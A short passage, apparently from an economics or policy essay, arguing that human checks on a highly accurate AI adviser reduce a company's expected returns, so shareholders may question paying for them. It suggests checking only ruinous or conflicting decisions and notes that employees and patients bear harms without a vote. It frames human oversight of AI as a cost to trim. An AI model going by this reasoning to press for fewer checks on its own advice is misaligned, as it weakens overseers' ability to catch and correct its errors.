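If the adviser is good enough, human checks can make a company's decisions worse, and neither waiting periods nor insurance discounts would solve that problem. If the adviser in the example were right 99% of the time, a company that followed every recommendation could expect $39 million per recommendation. One that made the same checks could expect $36.3 million, even with no rival to take its deals. Shareholders would then have good reason to question why the company was paying for the checks.

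A company could check the AI's advice less often, and only where a mistake would be ruinous or the directors had to choose between aims. A regulator that wanted more checks would need to argue from harm to people other than shareholders, such as employees who lose their jobs or patients who depend on the product. These people gain little when a company saves $1 million on checks, and they have no vote on the decision.
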